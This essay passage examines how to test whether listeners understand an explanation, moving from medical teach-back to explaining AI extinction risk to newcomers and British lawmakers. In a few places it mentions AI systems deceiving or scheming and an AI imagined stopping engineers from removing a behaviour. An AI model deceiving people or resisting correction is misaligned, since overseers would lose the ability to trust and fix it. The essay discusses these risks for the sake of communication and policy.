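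Teach-back only partly avoids the weakness of paraphrase. Asking patients to use their own words demands more of them than letting them repeat the clinician's, and the clinician can correct mistakes. But the review of surgical consent defines the method as giving information with several checks for recall, and someone can recall an instruction without being able to carry it out. In a trial by Carroll and colleagues, 93.4% of carers in the teach-back group could report the child's dose correctly, yet 30.4% made some error in measuring it at home, so most of those who made an error must have known the dose. The errors were mostly small, averaging 1% across the group, and measuring a liquid depends on dexterity as well as understanding.

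*Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* describes a study by White and colleagues in which patients who gave correct teach-back answers in hospital were not significantly less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. Readmission depends on much besides understanding, which weakens this result as evidence against the method.

For many instructions, people mainly need to remember what to do. A parent who remembers to give 5 ml twice a day doesn't need to know any pharmacology. For practical skills, some of the trials added "show-back", in which the carer demonstrates the task. This is much closer to an application question. When an instruction requires judgement, a clinician could ask, for example, what the parent would do if the child vomited soon after a dose.

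### Other reasons an explanation can fail

A listener may fail an application question for reasons other than a faulty explanation, and more explaining won't always help. Commenters under the 2007 posts raised several possibilities.

Some thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated the need for teachers, since a motivated person with good textbooks and enough time can learn anything. If so, people who have only read a textbook should be able to solve new problems, and no doubt many can, but they need exercises to find out whether they have understood it. One commenter under *Double Illusion of Transparency* had loved *QED*, Richard Feynman's popular book on quantum physics, at nine, and was shocked years later to find that it hadn't taught them any physics. Others replied that it had probably taught them something. Readers also can't ask a book about a prerequisite they are missing.

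The listener may also not want to understand. One commenter suggested that people often feign interest out of politeness, and may even deceive themselves. Such a listener will probably give careless answers throughout, even to easy questions, and improve when the subject touches something they care about. Someone who lacks a prerequisite will more often answer well up to a certain point and then fail.

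A listener may also understand an explanation and disagree with it. As a commenter pointed out, a creationist might know exactly what the biologist means and reply that "God did it" is an even simpler explanation. The explainer can check by asking the listener what the theory predicts, rather than whether it is true. A listener who can say which fossils a biologist would expect to find doesn't need a more basic explanation, even if they still think the biologist is wrong.

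Sometimes the explainer is confused. Good signs of this are that the explainer can't answer the application question either, or can only repeat the same phrases when the listener asks for a new example. Failing to explain the idea to a layman is a weaker sign, and one commenter went too far in proposing that anyone who can't do this, given enough time, doesn't understand the idea. Another commenter pointed out that a distinguished mathematician may be worse at explaining arithmetic to eight-year-olds than an experienced teacher who knows less mathematics.

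Finally, the idea may be nonsense. In that case nobody will think of an application question, or people who claim to understand the idea will give conflicting answers to the question. One commenter used to ask people how saying that Sony had set the PlayStation 3's "price point" too high differed from saying that it had set the price too high. If there is no difference, "price point" means nothing more than "price".

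Explainers are unlikely to suspect their own ideas, and they can always use the flattering excuse that the listener is too many inferential steps away. One commenter defended listeners who reject a claim until someone has laid out every step, because people who accept distant conclusions on trust have no way to tell the true ones from humbug.

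## Explaining AI risk to newcomers and lawmakers

Yudkowsky wanted to explain artificial intelligence, but the conversation on IRC convinced him that he was starting in the wrong place. According to *Double Illusion of Transparency*, nothing he said about AI would make sense to people who lacked his ideas about human rationality, which depended on Bayes's theorem. They would just decide that "emergence" was a better explanation. So he wrote off his work from before 2003 and started again with the Bayes essay, because most introductions he found online gave the theorem without the reason it mattered. By 2007 he thought he needed to start even earlier than Bayes.

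His argument about AI has several steps. Companies may build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task. Developers train such systems instead of programming their behaviour, so they may end up with goals nobody intended. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone. A newcomer can learn this last step in a few seconds without learning the others.

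Yudkowsky also noticed that experts have a reason not to admit how much background their subjects require. Physicists seeking funding from Congress, for example, can't easily tell its members that the work is too hard for them to understand.

### Later uses in AI safety

Several later posts about AI safety link to Yudkowsky's, including John Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* (2022), which is about explanations between specialists. Wentworth works on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He thought many of his colleagues explained their results badly. One of his own posts took so much work to explain that it appeared about two months after he had the rough mathematics. He wanted other people to specialise in explaining research, and thought inventing new examples was among the scarcest skills. A wave of contests and training projects followed, but a later reviewer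 found many of the results "kinda meh", since most of the writers were beginners.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth uses the term "double illusion". He compares people who hope an AI will solve alignment to the client in a comic sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. One way such a request can fail is that both parties think they have communicated when neither knows what the other has in mind, which is the common reading of the term.

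His main example is closer to Yudkowsky's second illusion. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has proposed. A colleague inspects the model's workings and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer. But a prediction about text may have nothing to do with whether the plan is good. They have interpreted the answer as if a person had given it. The example fits today's assistants less well than early models that merely continued a text, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

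Wentworth's remedy is that people with questions about alignment should learn more about it themselves. A reviewer objected that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so people can still get some value from an expert. This seems right when they can check the answer without relying on the expert's explanation.

In May 2025, Soares's *Eliezer and I wrote a book* announced *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Yudkowsky had written for a broad audience. The announcement also links to the 2007 post. When a commenter asked whether informed sceptics had read the drafts, Soares replied that the focus groups had been more like "completely uninformed folks". That is the right audience for testing a book for newcomers, but he doesn't say whether anyone tested what they had understood. One early reader was delighted to follow the whole argument for the first time. Collier,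 reviewing the book in *More Was Possible*, complained of premises that "aren't fully explained" and could not guess whether newcomers would find it convincing.

Another commenter described newcomers who listen to the case for extinction and reply, "That's neat. Hey, how about that weather?" Someone else had told their father that they didn't expect anyone to survive the next couple of decades. He took this calmly, but was horrified to learn later that his child wasn't saving for retirement. He may not have believed the prediction, or he may have heard it as the sort of thing people say about the future. The remark about retirement was useful because it gave him a consequence to react to.

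### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) found that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT occasionally, for instance to help with a speech. They had few staff and little time to learn more, and many welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions".

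García Martínez quotes Yudkowsky on inferential distance. She advises replacing terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems" with plain descriptions, and explaining how AI works before mentioning that it might scheme. She also corrects the assumption that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme.

Parliamentarians are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time, so she gives more weight to what they do afterwards, such as introducing a colleague or supporting the campaign in public. Their staff are more candid about what they don't understand, and she recommends trying new explanations on them first.

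A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, too short to cover all the prerequisites, so García Martínez starts by appealing to authority. She shows the parliamentarian a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and points out the scientists and heads of AI companies who signed it. Then she explains what worries them.

Lawmakers can reasonably start by relying on the names of the experts behind a claim. They can't check every expert claim themselves, and they regulate medicines without understanding pharmacology. But a lawmaker who relies only on names will struggle when other experts disagree.

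### What a signature shows

The campaign asks parliamentarians to sign its own statement. In her first report, García Martínez wrote that one in three of those she met had signed. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, and over 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign. Writing for ControlAI in March, Andrea (2026) wrote that about one in two briefed UK lawmakers go on to support it.

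lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and disclosed the conflict of interest, published a fuller assessment. It gives 125 signatories as of 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. There had been over 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after one.

In her 2026 update, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that lawmakers have understood the problem, are concerned and are willing to say so openly. A signature is good evidence that they are willing to speak openly, and probably that they are concerned, but it is much weaker evidence that they understand the problem.

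In the first sentence of the statement, signatories report that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk. That is true whether or not the experts are right. Signatories do take a position later, when they agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and call for binding regulation. But they never have to explain why superintelligent AI would be dangerous, so they can sign without understanding the argument.

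Some politicians signed without a briefing. If each of the 160 or so meetings was with one politician who had not yet signed, a signing rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures, leaving nearly 50 from other sources. This estimate is rough because several politicians may have attended the same meeting and some meetings were follow-ups. ControlAI credits only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

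García Martínez also reports that recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, because parliamentarians saw trusted colleagues taking part. A later signature is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than an early one. The rise from one in three to nearly one in two could reflect clearer explanations, or simply more colleagues on the list.

The conversion rate doesn't show how many signatories understand the argument. Suppose that half of the lawmakers understand it after a briefing. If the signing rate is 80% among those who understand and 17% among the rest, 48.5% of the lawmakers sign, and 82% of the signatories understand. If the rates are 60% and 37%, 48.5% still sign, but only 62% of the signatories understand. A lawmaker may also understand the argument and refuse to sign because they think the risk is small or oppose the regulation.

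In the campaign's defence, ControlAI is trying to make the risk common knowledge, so that each politician knows that others are worried too. Public commitments help with this even when the people making them understand the argument only roughly. García Martínez also wants supporters to be able to explain in their own words why they signed when constituents ask. She recommends short, memorable phrases because a dense argument may persuade someone in the meeting but soon be forgotten. Still, Andrea argues that countries won't make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence without "genuine understanding and conviction", so by ControlAI's own account signatures are not enough.

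Speaking in Parliament demands more than signing. García Martínez reports that members raised superintelligence in two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium, and repeatedly questioned ministers about the government's plans. She doesn't report the members' reasons, but Hansard, the official record, should include any they gave. A member who explains why developers can't simply program an AI to be safe, and can answer another member's objection, gives better evidence of understanding than one who repeats the experts' warning.

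In March 2026, Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, drafted an amendment that would let the government order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment shows that some supporters will act, but its wording is poor evidence of what they understand, because ControlAI helped draft it.

### "AI is grown, not built"

García Martínez recommends memorable phrases such as "AI is grown, not built". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI system learns its abilities from large amounts of data, and inspecting it reveals little about how it works. The phrase is short and fairly accurate, but a listener can repeat it without knowing what it rules out.

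An explainer could ask, "If a model has started deceiving people, could engineers stop it by deleting the line of code responsible?" There is usually no such line, so a listener who has just said that AI is "grown, not built" but answers "yes" has learned the phrase without the idea. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed the deceptive behaviour seen in AI systems, so the question tests something many of them don't already know.

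Since a listener could guess "no", the explainer should also ask why. The reasons people give might include these:

| Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "Yes, if they can find it." | The listener thinks a programmer wrote the behaviour. |
| "No, the AI would stop them." | The listener imagines an AI defending itself, and may still think the line exists. |
| "No, the company would lose money." | The listener is thinking about motives and hasn't considered how AI works. |
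| "No, so nothing can be done." | The listener has the main idea but takes it too far. |
| "No, nobody wrote that line. They would have to retrain it or restrict what it can do." | The listener understands. |

Someone who answers "yes" needs to go back to some or all of these prerequisites:

1. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, so deleting a rule can remove the behaviour it produces.
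2. AI developers write training code, which repeatedly adjusts a huge collection of numbers, called weights, so that the system's outputs score better.
3. What the system has learned is in the weights, and the training code contains no list of its future behaviours.
4. Developers can observe what a model does, but they can't reliably read from the weights what it will do in a new situation.

A second question tests whether the listener can apply these ideas to a new case. If a company publishes all its training code, could an inspector tell from the code alone whether the finished model will lie? The inspector could not, because the same code can produce models that behave differently if the training data is different.

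An unexpected answer may be correct. Researchers can sometimes train a model on a task, record how its weights change, and then subtract that change from a model's weights to make it worse at the task. An expert thinking of this might say that engineers can, in a sense, delete a behaviour. The explainer would be wrong to send that expert back to the first prerequisite.

The phrase also covers only part of the argument. Because nobody wrote an AI's behaviour line by line, there is reason to doubt that developers can guarantee good behaviour. But this doesn't show that training will produce dangerous goals, or that an AI with such goals could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. A listener can answer both questions correctly and still reject the conclusion.

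### Misunderstanding and disagreement

Some people who understand the argument well do reject it. In a podcast interview, Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied in 2023 with *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, which goes through the interview claim by claim and puts the chance of doom at around 5%.

Yudkowsky argues that evolution shaped people to want foods such as honey and gazelle meat, yet modern people want ice cream, which didn't exist then. An AI might similarly come to want things its training never aimed at. Pope replies that evolution shaped the human learning process, and that people learn to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. He therefore sees ancestral and modern people as two separately trained systems, one rewarded for pursuing gazelles and the other for pursuing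 ice cream. The difference in what they want is unsurprising, and tells us little about how a single system will behave once it leaves training. Yudkowsky may have a good answer to this objection, but explaining evolution to Pope again would not address it.

Pope did misunderstand Yudkowsky on another point. Yudkowsky had said that people get smarter over their lives, but current AI does not get smarter as it runs. Pope thought he meant that models don't get better at learning during training, and objected that they do. Yudkowsky answered that Pope had "completely misunderstood" him. He had meant that GPT-4 doesn't learn each time someone uses it. Pope was surprised, because he had read a great deal of Yudkowsky's work. He accepted the correction but still thought the argument was wrong. He argued that developers can already build systems that learn continuously, so this ability would not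 suddenly produce much faster progress.

Elsewhere Pope caught an ambiguity himself. Yudkowsky had said that someone building a rocket for the first time should not expect an error to make it fly higher. When Pope watched the interview, he took this to be about Yudkowsky's own possible errors. He realised only after transcribing the passage that it might be about optimists' errors, in which case he had little objection.

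Inferential distance can explain why a listener rejects a claim, but appealing to it can also protect the claim from criticism. If an advocate takes agreement as a sign that listeners have understood and objections as a sign that they haven't, no conversation can count against the claim. The advocate will conclude that anyone who objects needs more background, even if they have already been given some.

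Defenders of the 2025 book sometimes come close to this. The alternative title of *The title is reasonable* says that critics don't really disagree with the book's core thesis "if you pay attention to what it actually says". Some critics may have misread the book, and it is fair to tell them so when the defender can point to the sentence they misread and explain what it means, as Yudkowsky did with Pope.

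Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wanted to engage with people who think AI will destroy the world, but wrote that they found "no standard argument to respond to" and chose the book as the closest thing to one. Without a standard argument, a critic who refutes one version may be told that the real argument is a different one. Pope cites Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop their own language, which sceptical outsiders seldom bother to learn. Outsiders then attack the general plausibility of the belief rather than the specific arguments for it. Each side can conclude that the other has failed to engage.

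It would help if each side restated the other's view, to the other's satisfaction, before arguing against it. If Pope had first said what he thought Yudkowsky meant about AI that learns as it runs, Yudkowsky could have corrected him before Pope wrote his objection.

This is still a paraphrase, and a clever opponent could produce a good one from memory. A harder test is for each side to predict how the other would answer a new question. Pope might predict what Yudkowsky would expect from an AI whose developers had never rewarded it for lying, and Yudkowsky might predict what Pope would expect. If both predict correctly and still disagree, neither needs the other to explain the basics again.
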